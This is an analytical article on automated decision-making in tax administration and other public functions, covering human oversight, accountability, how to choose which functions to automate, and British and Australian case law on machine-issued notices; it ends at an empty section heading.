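# Automating taxation and other public functions with big data: human oversight and accountability

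## What changes when a public decision is automated

Governments make an enormous number of decisions about individuals, including assessing every tax return and benefit claim. Until a few decades ago, officials did this by reading files, but software now does much of it. Big data systems combine large sets of records, often from several bodies, to calculate amounts, flag suspicious cases, score cases or decide them. Insurers and employers use such systems too.

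Taxation was an early candidate for automation. Researchers were already applying a program called Taxman to corporate tax law in the 1970s, according to de la Feria and Grau Ruiz (2022). Their paper, *The Robotisation of Tax Administration*, identifies three main types of tool now in use: software that identifies risky taxpayers, software that matches buyers' and sellers' invoices in real time, and software that helps people file. South Korea was matching invoices as early as 1976, and Israel moved its invoice matching to an electronic warehouse in 2010. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in production by May 2024, according to Guglyuvatyy (2025) in *Balancing innovation and integrity*, and the United States Internal Revenue Service keeps an inventory of its own AI uses.

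### One return, from wage slip to appeal

An income tax return goes through much the same stages in most tax offices. In an invented example, a taxpayer earned 40,000 in wages and declares 450 in bank interest and a 3,000 deduction for travel to work. The tax is 20 per cent of everything above an allowance of 10,000.

First, employers report wages, banks report interest, and the system matches each record to a taxpayer's number. Clerks once did this with paper slips; now they handle the records the system can't match because of a misspelt name or an old address. A manager decides which organisations' data the office accepts and how poor the data can be before the office returns it. In this case, the bank reports all 900 in interest under one name, although the taxpayer shares the account with a sister.

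The system then calculates the tax on the return as filed, which is 20 per cent of 27,450, or 5,490. No clerk handles an ordinary return at this point. The manager's part came earlier, when programmers turned the tax statute into code and somebody had to approve the result.

The next step is data matching, which compares records about the same person from two or more sources to find discrepancies. The software finds 900 where the taxpayer wrote 450. It may feed that difference, together with the large travel deduction, into a risk score, a number used to rank cases by the estimated chance or size of error or fraud. Clerks have no role in this step, but managers choose what the score should estimate. Ranking by the chance of an error puts different people at the top of the list than ranking by the money at stake.

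Selection for audit depends on the ranking and on the number of staff. If the office can examine 1,000 returns, the manager sets the cut-off so that the system passes on the top 1,000, and a clerk may strike some out. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 contain an error. The precision of the selection, meaning the share of flagged returns that contain an error, is then 30 per cent. The other 700, including our taxpayer's, are false positives, meaning correct returns that the system flagged as wrong.

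A caseworker now opens the file and sees the score, the mismatch and perhaps a proposed correction. This is case review, a person's check of one case before or after the system's output takes effect. The caseworker can write to the taxpayer, ask the bank about the account, or accept the proposal. Departing from the proposal is called an override. The manager decides how many minutes each case gets and whether overrides, unlike acceptances, need a written reason. Both decisions affect what the caseworker does, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking.

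If nobody notices the sister, the office counts all 900 as income, disallows the travel deduction for want of receipts and arrives at a tax of 6,180. The system prints a demand for the difference, 690. An official may have to sign it, or it may go out unsigned if the law and the managers allow that. (Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at this stage.)

The taxpayer can object. A second official, and then a tribunal or court, reviews the bank's papers and the receipts and cancels the 690. To do this, the official needs the system's log of which records and which version of the rules produced the figure. The manager needs to learn from the appeal how many other shared accounts the bank has filed under one name.

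### Where the rule comes from, and who decides

Programmers write the rules for calculating tax, but the risk score often comes from a model trained on past audits to find which features of a return went with errors. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes, starting with this distinction between rules that people write in code and rules that software learns from data.

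A lawyer can, in principle, check a coded rule line by line against the statute, but no one can keep thousands of intersecting rules in mind. Even a rule that is easy to read can discriminate when applied to real records. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who took maternity leave. With a learned model, there may be no clause to compare with the statute, only a pattern in old cases, which reflect whatever the auditors of the time tended to look for.

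An automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Under decision support, a semi-automated arrangement, the system proposes, flags or scores and a person formally decides. Either arrangement can use coded or learned rules. In our taxpayer's case, a coded calculation took effect by itself and a caseworker could set aside a learned score, but an office could also let a learned score trigger the demand. Guglyuvatyy calls the line between supporting a decision and determining what a taxpayer owes critical, and reports that tax authorities have not yet used AI extensively to determine what taxpayers owe. The distinction depends heavily on whether the person who formally decides also does so in practice.

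### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of student grants in the Netherlands. The officials who first awarded them were street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They could grant a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The only check on them was that line chiefs had to sign off on decisions.

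Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forces an office to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions need fixed categories, which require a standard assessment, which in turn requires a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they could do little more than press a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Act of 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the agency began to do without the typists, as students entered their own data and the system drew on income records from the tax authorities.

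Bovens and Zouridis call the three arrangements street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the computer | Records data | Assesses cases | Runs and controls the whole process |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Staff at the centre | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
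| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None in execution |

The first change was to speeding fines, which were automated in a single year, 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a central agency's computer sent a fixed fine, and a missing sign was no longer grounds for reducing it.

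One benefit of automation is that software does not judge people on what an official might happen to notice, such as who has come by car. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz add that it removes unwanted variation between officials' judgements and leaves less room for bribes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest from this that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three. This is only one piece of research, but it casts doubt on the idea that keeping a person at a screen is a safe compromise.

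In a system-level office, discretion passes from caseworkers to the designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who settle what a vague term means and which definition the software will use. The designers of the student-grant system put one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. In the tax example, somebody decided that interest belongs to the person under whose name the bank reports it. A designer who misjudges shared accounts harms everyone who has one, rather than the single taxpayer a caseworker's mistake would harm.

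Bovens and Zouridis also feared rigidity, since software applies a rule even where the circumstances make it absurd. They proposed hardship clauses, a review for parliament of how each new law will be translated into code, and public access to the decision trees. But their argument rests on two Dutch agencies that handle large caseloads under if-then rules, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. It also concerns rules that people write, whereas the designers of a learned model choose the past cases and the outcome to predict, and nobody writes down the criterion that singles out a taxpayer.

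### Reviewing cases and running the system

In the old grants office, a chief's signature checked the individual decision and gave the chief some control over how the office as a whole made decisions. Automation separates these functions into case review, which covers individual files, and managerial oversight, which is control of the whole system: its purpose, rules, thresholds, staffing and errors, and whether it continues.

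An office can review individual cases without overseeing the system as a whole, and vice versa. Suppose an office handles a million returns a year and 2 per cent of them involve a shared account filed under one name. The matching rule then produces 20,000 wrong flags. A diligent caseworker who clears thirty a week clears about 1,500 in a year, every one correctly, but the rule stays the same because nobody in charge of it has counted the corrections. With the Dutch speeding fines, no official reviews a case before the fine goes out, but managers could still test the cameras, check a sample of fines and halt the system if they found too many errors.

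Australia's tax office seems closer to the first condition. Guglyuvatyy reports that human oversight of adverse tax decisions formally remains in place there. He also cites a 2024 Australian National Audit Office report, which found that 74 per cent of the AI models in production lacked completed data ethics assessments, and notes that the tax office has acknowledged its staff are becoming less able to explain the models' outputs. A missing assessment does not make a model bad, but it does mean that managers were using most of their models without having finished assessing whether they should. A caseworker reviewing a single case cannot make up for that.

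### Who must answer for the demand

Oversight can stay inside the office, but accountability requires someone who can call the office to answer. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a resignation or bad publicity. The possibility of consequences is enough. Publishing a tax model's code may help, but it does not amount to accountability, because publication alone obliges nobody to answer a forum's questions. Instructions that a manager gives in advance are not accountability either, and Bovens would class them as control.

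The demand for 690 creates several such relations. The tax office must explain to the tribunal why it counted 900 as income, and the tribunal can annul the demand. The minister answers to parliament for the matching programme. The caseworker answers to a team manager, who answers to a superior and is therefore the forum in one relation and the actor in the other. An audit office can examine the programme and expose its faults, but it usually cannot enforce a remedy, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the tax office.

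Automation makes it harder to identify the actor who should answer for a decision. A bank employee filed the account under one name, a programmer wrote the matching rule, a manager approved it and a caseworker let the result through. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor. It can hold the highest official responsible and let superiors call their subordinates to account. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, though he thinks this is hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairest, though outsiders often struggle to establish who contributed what.

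Courts often treat the organisation as the actor, so the taxpayer does not have to pay the 690 and the programmer never appears in court. An accountability gap exists when no forum can make anyone explain the rule, correct it or bear the consequences of the harm. Some governments guard against this by naming a senior responsible owner, the one official who answers for a programme and must approve major changes to it.

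### Forecasts of 1958 and 2015

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the Harvard Business Review that computers and management science would transform the structure of firms and reduce the number of middle managers. Drucker observed in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that a twenty-year boom in middle management began just as such predictions were circulating. Firms did cut managers from the early 1980s, but *Middle Management Downsizing*, an article in the journal Management Science, described three decades of research on whether computers were the cause as inconsistent. The article looked for an explanation in how far a firm centralised its decisions and its control of computing. If that is right, buying a scoring system does not by itself determine what a tax office's managers will control.

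By 2015 the worry extended to government data. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) drew on 816 responses from information technology executives and experts, 83 per cent of whom expected some government to have replaced its census with big-data sources by 2025. The report lists automated tax filings among the expected benefits and "Accountability (who owns the algorithm?)" among the negative impacts. The survey asked when each change would happen, so the accountability entry reflects the view of the council behind the report and is not a finding about industry opinion. Ownership is also easier to establish than responsibility for explaining a result. A contract will usually show who owns a matching program, but the taxpayer with the shared account would still not know who has to explain the 690.

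## Choosing which functions to automate

Filling in returns, answering the telephone, choosing whom to audit and collecting debts are separate functions, and a tax office can automate one without the others. Software suits some of these functions far better than others. Senior managers usually choose which to automate, long before any caseworker or taxpayer encounters the system.

### What offices and firms automate today

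The broadest figures on tax administrations' use of AI come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) covers 58 jurisdictions. In 2023, 69 per cent of their tax administrations used AI, up from 9 per cent in 2016, and another 24 per cent were introducing it. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) gives a higher figure of over 90 per cent because it counts both groups.

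Much automation needs no AI. According to the OECD, almost 88 per cent of tax administrations pre-fill income tax returns, so the form already contains what employers, banks and others have reported when the taxpayer first sees it. About 71 per cent use chatbots or other virtual assistants.

Figures for firms are less detailed. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) cites OECD estimates that 20 per cent of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52 per cent of those with 250 or more. These figures do not separate uses such as hiring and invoicing, so the lower half of the table describes common practice, which varies widely between companies.

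| Function | What software does | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | |
| Pre-filled returns and automatic assessment | Enters reported income and some deductions; in some countries completes the whole return | The taxpayer checks the result; in some countries silence counts as agreement |
| Audit selection | Scores returns, finds anomalies, compares aerial photographs with declarations | An official usually decides whether to open an audit |
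| Refunds | Calculates the refund and picks out suspicious claims | Ordinary refunds often need no official; staff examine the suspicious ones |
| Debt collection | Predicts whether a call, letter or visit will work, and when to ring | Staff handle disputes and usually decide on harsher measures |
| Benefit eligibility | Takes income from tax records and calculates the entitlement | Can be fully automatic where income settles the matter; caseworkers assess health and household circumstances |
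| Taxpayer enquiries | Answers routine questions by text or voice | Staff take the questions that the software cannot answer |
| **Firms** | | |
| Credit | Scores applicants, sometimes with tax data that they agree to share | Often fully automatic for small standard loans |
| Insurance claims | Checks the policy and flags unusual claims | Can pay small claims alone; staff review large or disputed ones |
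| Invoice control | Compares invoice, order and delivery note | Pays or queues matching invoices; clerks resolve mismatches |
| Hiring | Sorts and ranks applications | Recruiters interview and choose, but may never see the low-ranked |
| Staff scheduling | Forecasts demand and drafts the rota | A manager can change the draft |

In most rows of the table, software prepares or sorts the cases and people handle the unusual ones. Japan's tax agency, for instance, uses a model to predict when people who owe tax are likely to answer the phone. The OECD reports that the response rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The agency automated the timing of the call, which is a much smaller step than automating the decision to seize someone's wages.

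The OECD's 2024 figures for the use of AI in compliance work are 74.4 per cent for detecting evasion and fraud and 64.1 per cent for assessing risk. These are probably shares of only the administrations that use AI. *Welcome to the tech enabled tax administration of the future* (OECD, 2025) puts that group at just over 70 per cent of all administrations. If so, about half of all administrations use AI for each purpose. OECD slides from January 2026 appear to give a lower figure, around 44 per cent, for the use of AI to help officials make administrative decisions.

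### The inventory of the Internal Revenue Service

Federal law requires United States agencies, including the tax agency, the IRS, to list their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS's list grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. By December 2025 it had reached 225, according to a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax that ExecutiveGov (2026) summarises.

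Early growth was slower than the inventory suggests. The IRS had started 42 of the 126 uses before June 2022 but listed only 10 in its first inventory. Going by start dates, the number of uses roughly tripled in three years, while the inventory grew more than twelvefold. The definition also changed, as agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Some of the later rise to 225 may also come from old projects that staff reported late.

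The IRS classed 77 of the 126 uses, or 61 per cent, as still in development. Of the 43 aimed at tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. In most of the 43, the software produces a score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. Taxpayer services were further along, with over half of their 24 uses in operation. Their voicebots and chatbots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025.

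Outsiders could not have judged from the public list whether the IRS had chosen well, because the agency could withhold 65 of the 126 uses from public reporting, either as too sensitive or as exempt research. GAO also found that the internal inventory omitted some tools for building criminal cases, and that more than a quarter of its entries gave no information on how the use would benefit the agency. Without a record of a system's purpose, managers will struggle to judge later whether it worked.

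### The case for automating

Speed is the most obvious gain. An OECD official said in June 2026 that some tax authorities had cut the time spent tracking unpaid value-added tax from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). South Korea's tax service answered 26 per cent of incoming calls in 2023 and 98 per cent in 2024, after it launched a helpline with a voice assistant. The assistant took about three-quarters of the 1.42 million calls. An unanswered call is also a failure for someone with a filing deadline, so comparing software with a patient, well-informed official is unfair if no official would have answered.

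Many offices no longer have the staff to go back to manual work. Staff numbers are falling in 60 per cent of the administrations the OECD surveyed, and the average population per employee grew by around 15 per cent between 2014 and 2023. The IRS lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Software also reduces variation between officials and leaves less room for bribes, as de la Feria and Grau Ruiz point out. If a rule is wrong, a manager can correct it once for everybody, whereas caseworkers will each keep interpreting a vague instruction differently. Someone could still build favouritism into the rules, but a written rule leaves more evidence for an investigator than a private conversation does.

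Pre-filling tax returns saves people work. In Brazil, a doctor's electronic receipt appears as a deduction in the patient's return and as income in the doctor's, so neither has to keep the paper. The people who gain most may be those who never file. Canada grants certain benefits only to people who file a return, although people with low incomes do not have to file one, and a government audit in 2022 found that some of them may be missing money they are entitled to. Israel's tax authority wrote to about 800,000 people who had overpaid or had not claimed a tax benefit. One in ten applied, and they received about 340 million shekels in total, or some 4,250 each. A system that automatically paid people what the records showed they were owed would also have reached those who did not respond to the letter.

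Some of these gains are uncertain. The share of returns that arrive on time has not improved since 2014, despite electronic filing and pre-filling, though these may still have made returns easier to complete. The number of calls answered also doesn't show whether the answers were correct. Canada's auditor general found that the tax agency's old chatbot was right only about a third of the time, according to an article by a Canadian tax lawyer on Mondaq. The agency claims 90 per cent accuracy for the replacement it launched in November 2025, but that figure comes from its own tests before release, and nobody independent has confirmed it.

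### Six tests

Whether a function is a good candidate for automation depends on how fully the rule determines the outcome, how complete the data are, how much judgement the work needs, how serious each kind of error is, whether someone can undo it, and how many cases there are.

A rule is determinate if two competent officials with the same facts reach the same answer. An office can test this before it buys anything by giving the same 200 closed files to two officials separately and counting the disagreements. If they differ on four, the rule is clear enough to program, but if they differ on fifty, the programmer will have to settle a question of law or policy that the officials have not settled.

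Data are complete if the office holds every fact the rule requires, about the right person and the right period. Complete data can still be wrong. The IRS runs several of its audit-selection models on a central data warehouse. The warehouse's web page includes advice not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspector general examined five of these models and found records of data quality testing for one. IRS staff said they had also checked the others.

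A function can also be hard to automate because it requires judgement, which is a different problem from a vague rule or a missing fact. An official may have to decide whether a witness is telling the truth, or whether a flood excuses a late filing. More data helps only a little, because people will give excuses that nobody listed in advance.

Whether to automate a function depends partly on how much harm its errors would do and whether they can be reversed. A tax office can demand money from someone who owes nothing or fail to demand it from someone who does, and these errors seldom do equal harm. Some errors are easy to reverse. Ireland's tax authority uses software to sort incoming enquiries with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with under 65 per cent when taxpayers chose the category themselves. A taxpayer whose enquiry is misrouted loses little but time, because the office can send it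 on the next day. Wrongly collected tax can be harder to put right, because the office can repay the money with interest but cannot give back a home that the taxpayer sold to pay it.

Whether a function is worth the effort of automating depends on how many cases it handles, because an office must build, test and maintain the system even if there are few. When there are many, any mistake in the rule also affects more cases.

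### A wage earner, a suspected fraud and a disability claim

| Test | Wage earner's assessment | Fraud finding | Disability assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A formula | Depends on intent | Depends on how far a condition limits the person |
| Data | Employer reports nearly everything | Show a discrepancy but not its reason | Show a diagnosis more often than daily life |
| Judgement | Little | Much | Much |
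| Worst error | Wrong bill | Penalty or prosecution of an honest person | Refusal of someone who cannot work |
| Undoing it | Correct the bill and repay | Reputation may not recover | Back-payment comes after months without income |
| Volume | Very high | Low | Moderate |

An example with invented figures shows how the tests interact. Suppose an office assesses a million wage earners a year, and each return costs 8 for an official to check. Software would save the office 8 million a year in checking and cost 2 million a year to run. Officials get 1 per cent of returns wrong and the software would get 2 per cent wrong, which means 10,000 more errors a year. If each wrong bill costs the office and the taxpayer 60 to correct, the extra errors would cost 600,000, and the net gain from automation would be 5.4 million a year.

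Suppose that a benefit agency assesses 20,000 disability claims at 200 each. Software would save 4 million and again cost 2 million to run, but it would wrongly refuse an extra 5 per cent of claimants, or 1,000 people. If each wrong refusal does 10,000 worth of harm through lost income, debt and worse health, the total harm is 10 million and automation produces a net loss of 8 million, even though it saves 25 times as much per case as the tax assessment. If the agency could reverse wrong refusals within days and so cut the harm to 1,000 each, the same system would produce a net gain of 1 million. The result depends on the harm per error, which is the figure that offices are least likely to have.

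When an agency automates a function, it keeps the savings while claimants bear the harm, and a single figure for net benefit doesn't show this division. If the finance department leaves the harm to claimants out of its business case, automating disability claims will look like an excellent choice.

Fraud shows why the tests should apply to each step in the work and not to a whole department. In the earlier example, the system found 900 in interest where the taxpayer had declared 450. Software is well suited to finding that difference, but it should not conclude that the taxpayer lied, since the bank's record looks the same whether the taxpayer hid the money, forgot it or shared the account with a sister. A flag that leads to a letter takes up an hour of an honest taxpayer's time, while a finding of fraud can bring a penalty or a trial. The French tax authority divides the work this way when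 it compares aerial images with property declarations and passes suspected anomalies to people for review, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

A disability claim also contains steps that software can take. It can confirm the claimant's age and residence, collect medical records and calculate the payment once someone has decided the claim. An agency might go further and let software approve strong claims while sending every possible refusal to a person. That protects claimants from the worse error and shortens the queue, and queues matter: Canada's taxpayers' ombudsperson reported systemic delays in processing applications for the disability tax credit. The risk is that the agency later decides some approvals were mistaken and asks for the money back from people who have spent it. Automatic approval is therefore safest where the agency agrees in advance to bear the cost of its own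 mistakes. (Whether the law lets software decide such claims at all is a separate question, and the subject of an Australian bill.)

### Returns that an office can and cannot complete

Even tax assessment is suited to automation only where the tax office receives the necessary information. The OECD reports that, among administrations that pre-fill tax returns, 88 per cent include wages and 82 per cent include pensions, but only 58 per cent include interest and 40 per cent include capital gains. Just over a quarter include childcare expenses. Employers already report wages to the tax office, but childminders may not report their fees to anyone.

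In Canada, the tax agency could complete only about a third of returns from data it already holds, according to an April 2026 commentary by Alexandre Laurin for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian research body. A Mondaq article citing this estimate adds that automation cannot reliably handle the other two-thirds. That claim is stronger, and it suits the article's author, a lawyer who advises people with complicated returns. Some of the remaining returns may raise difficult legal questions, such as whether a scheme amounts to tax avoidance. Others may lack only a receipt or a childminder's name, which the agency could request or parliament could require someone to report. The one-third estimate therefore measures what Canada could automate with its present data and rules, and different reporting laws would change it.

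The Canadian government is automating simple tax returns first. Its SimpleFile service invites people with lower incomes and simple tax situations to file through a shortened process. Budget documents project large-scale automatic filing from 2027 and coverage of about 5.5 million people by 2029. The ombudsperson wants the tax agency to include everyone with a simple tax situation, whatever their income.

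South Africa's experience shows what can go wrong for people whose affairs do look simple. The South African Revenue Service issues automatic assessments from data that third parties submit. *Use of AI by SARS does impact on taxpayers’ rights*, by Setho, quotes Gert van Heerden of the South African Institute of Taxation, who said that if a third party makes a mistake, the taxpayer has to find out what it reported and how to correct it. He said people assume that an automatic assessment is simple and agree to it. Van Heerden gave no count of wrong assessments, and his institute represents tax practitioners, who lose work to automatic assessment. But the shared account shows how such an error could go unnoticed. A pre-filled return would show interest of 900, and a taxpayer who pressed "agree" would pay 90 too much, at 20 per cent on the sister's 450. The system would show no mismatch, because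 it would hold only the bank's figure.

Pre-filling tax returns moves the work of checking from the tax office to the taxpayer, so the accuracy of a return depends on how easily the taxpayer can check it. Showing who reported each figure and when, with a button to dispute it, makes this easier. Where silence counts as agreement, people who don't respond because they are ill, abroad or struggle with official letters are treated as having accepted whatever figures the system produced.

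Denmark's online tax system rejects changes to a tax assessment that look inconsistent or highly improbable, and the taxpayer must then amend the entry or contact the tax office. The checks stop over 500,000 taxpayers a year, and their final assessments differ from the rejected entries by nearly 1.1 billion kroner in total, or roughly 2,200 kroner each. Few of those blocked contact the office, which the OECD takes as a sign that the burden is minimal. It could equally mean that some people with unusual but genuine deductions gave up. The tax office could check which explanation is right by contacting a few hundred blocked taxpayers at random.

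### Canada's impact levels

Some governments set rules for part of this choice. In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a system. The questionnaire covers the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels.

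| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People must have set points at which to intervene, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | As for level III |

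Other duties, such as outside review of the system, also increase with the level. A wage earner's assessment would probably fall at level I or II, and a refusal of disability benefit at level III or above. The Directive gives most weight to how much harm an error would do and how easily it could be undone. This is sensible, because those are the tests an office under pressure to save money is most likely to skip.

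Its weakness is that it treats a human decision as the remedy for high stakes. A disability claim is hard to automate because the rule is open to interpretation and the records are sparse, and having a person sign the software's proposal fixes neither problem. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s also made the final decisions, but they could do little more than press a button. A department that reaches level III should first ask whether the software ought to propose an answer or only gather the documents.

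An impact questionnaire is useful only if agencies complete it. US federal agencies must also prepare impact assessments for AI that they class as high-impact. The inspector general examined five IRS uses of AI for selecting audits and found that two were already in operation without a documented assessment. The IRS has promised to finish the work by November 2026. At Spain's tax agency, the IT, business, security and legal departments all help assess an AI project, which cannot proceed if it fails the agency's ethical, legal or quality standards.

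An office can get around such rules by describing a system as mere assistance. The Directive's definition covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it, but the Canada Revenue Agency has maintained that its AI tools help it identify risks and allocate staff and do not make formal decisions, according to the article on Mondaq. No statute or regulation requires the agency to disclose which taxpayers those tools flag, or why, so a taxpayer who faces an audit has no reliable way to learn whether a score led to the audit.

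## Securing the legal power to decide by machine

Automating a public function can be practical in every respect and still lack a legal basis. Unlike a firm, which may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, a tax office needs statutory authority for each demand it makes. Parliaments wrote most tax statutes on the assumption that people would administer them.

### When the statute names an officer

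Under Britain's Taxes Management Act 1970, nobody has to file an income tax return until they receive a notice "given to him by an officer of the Board". The Board is an older name for the commissioners who run the tax authority. Computers now send these notices in bulk. Parliament may have used "officer" simply to mean the tax authority, in which case a computer can give the notice, or it may have wanted a person to be responsible for each one.

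The second reading is more persuasive the more judgement the officer's task requires. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, divides the powers of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, into mechanical and discretionary ones. A single section of the 1970 Act contains both kinds, letting an officer correct an obvious error in a return, such as an arithmetic mistake, and also amend a return when there is reason to believe something in it is incorrect. Changing £450 in bank interest to £900 because the bank reported £900 is discretionary, since somebody has to conclude that the bank is right.

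Hogan-Doran's *Computer says "no"* (2017) quotes an Australian judge, Melissa Perry, who warned that a power to delegate decisions to a human decision-maker does not necessarily extend to an automated system. It is also unclear whether the delegate would be the programmer, the policy-maker or the computer itself. Australia's Migration Act avoids this problem. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions, and a deeming provision treats those decisions as the minister's own.

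### Britain legislates backwards

Taxpayers who had filed late began to rely on the word "officer" to challenge their penalties. They argued that if no officer had given the notice, they had no duty to file and HMRC could not penalise them for filing late. In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that the notice did not have to name an officer, but that HMRC had to prove an officer had authorised it.

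Peter Marano's case shows how much could depend on that proof. HMRC sent him a notice in April 2013, and he missed the deadline of January 2014. In 2017 HMRC assessed him as owing £5,744,219 in tax and added £574,422 in late-filing penalties. Its evidence that an officer was responsible for the notice was a microfiche record and an entry in a computer system. The first tribunal inferred that officers must have programmed the computers, since the alternatives were hackers or a machine that wrote its own programs. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation, because nobody had testified about who set the criteria for sending notices or whose computers had sent them. It would have allowed his appeal on that ground alone.

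By then Parliament had changed the law. Under section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, HMRC itself may do anything that tax law allows one of its officers to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and with the same legal effect. The section counts as always having been in force. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal concluded that HMRC no longer has to prove an officer's involvement, only that the notice is its own. Marano lost because he did not dispute that the notice came from HMRC.

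Taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020 kept their victories unless a higher court had overturned the decision. HMRC had first proposed a cut-off of 31 October 2019, the day ministers announced the change. Anyone whose appeal was still pending lost the argument, even if it had been sound when they first made it.

Marano's argument had little to do with fairness, since statute fixed the penalties and nobody disputed that the computer had calculated them correctly. But the old burden of proof had the useful side effect of giving HMRC a reason to record which official had approved the criteria its computers applied. Section 103 removes that reason and does not replace it with a duty to keep such records.

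The section's reach is less certain than its wording suggests. Its examples include amendments to returns and assessments by the tax authority, some of which Nathwani classes as discretionary. But the Court of Appeal expressly left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement, and Lady Justice Asplin added that it "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". She did not define the term, and both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so nobody argued the point. In Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025), Nathwani uses her remark to support his call for legislation that would explicitly permit AI and give taxpayers enforceable safeguards. HMRC believed at the time that AI for automated decisions was still a few years away. Until a court or Parliament settles the matter, section 103 is a sound basis for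 issuing late-filing penalties by coded rules, but using a learned model to set the size of a discretionary penalty would have weak legal support.

### The letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An authorised officer discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter, which the officer did not read. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

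The office later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error. It refused to cancel the interest, then in 2016 cancelled only part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in the letter and could not decide it again. The original debt and the lump sum differed by about $318,000.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with Pintarich's reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel it, and he did not know that the template would mention it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely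 to arise often.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that. He thought the usual expectation that a person thinks before making a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and that the law's idea of a decision had to change with the technology. In his view, an authorised officer doing his ordinary work had sent what anyone would take for a decision. Kerr reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typescript without checking it, the office could not have disowned it. He also pointed out that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

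Kerr is more persuasive on incentives. The office chose the template and skipped the check, while Pintarich could not have known what the officer was thinking. But the ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The majority said that their description of a decision might not suit every legal question, and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter. They also refused to hear two arguments that might have helped Pintarich, because his lawyers raised them too late. These were that the letter formed a contract and that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on.

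Marano could not escape a burdensome notice by showing that no officer was involved, whereas Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because the officer responsible for it had not made up his mind. A taxpayer in Australia who receives a favourable template letter should therefore ask the tax office to confirm in writing that it has decided the specific request. The reasoning in Pintarich could also work against the office, because if a decision requires a mental process, a demand issued by a computer alone may not be a decision unless a statute deems it to be one.

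### Germany's open text field and China's asymmetry

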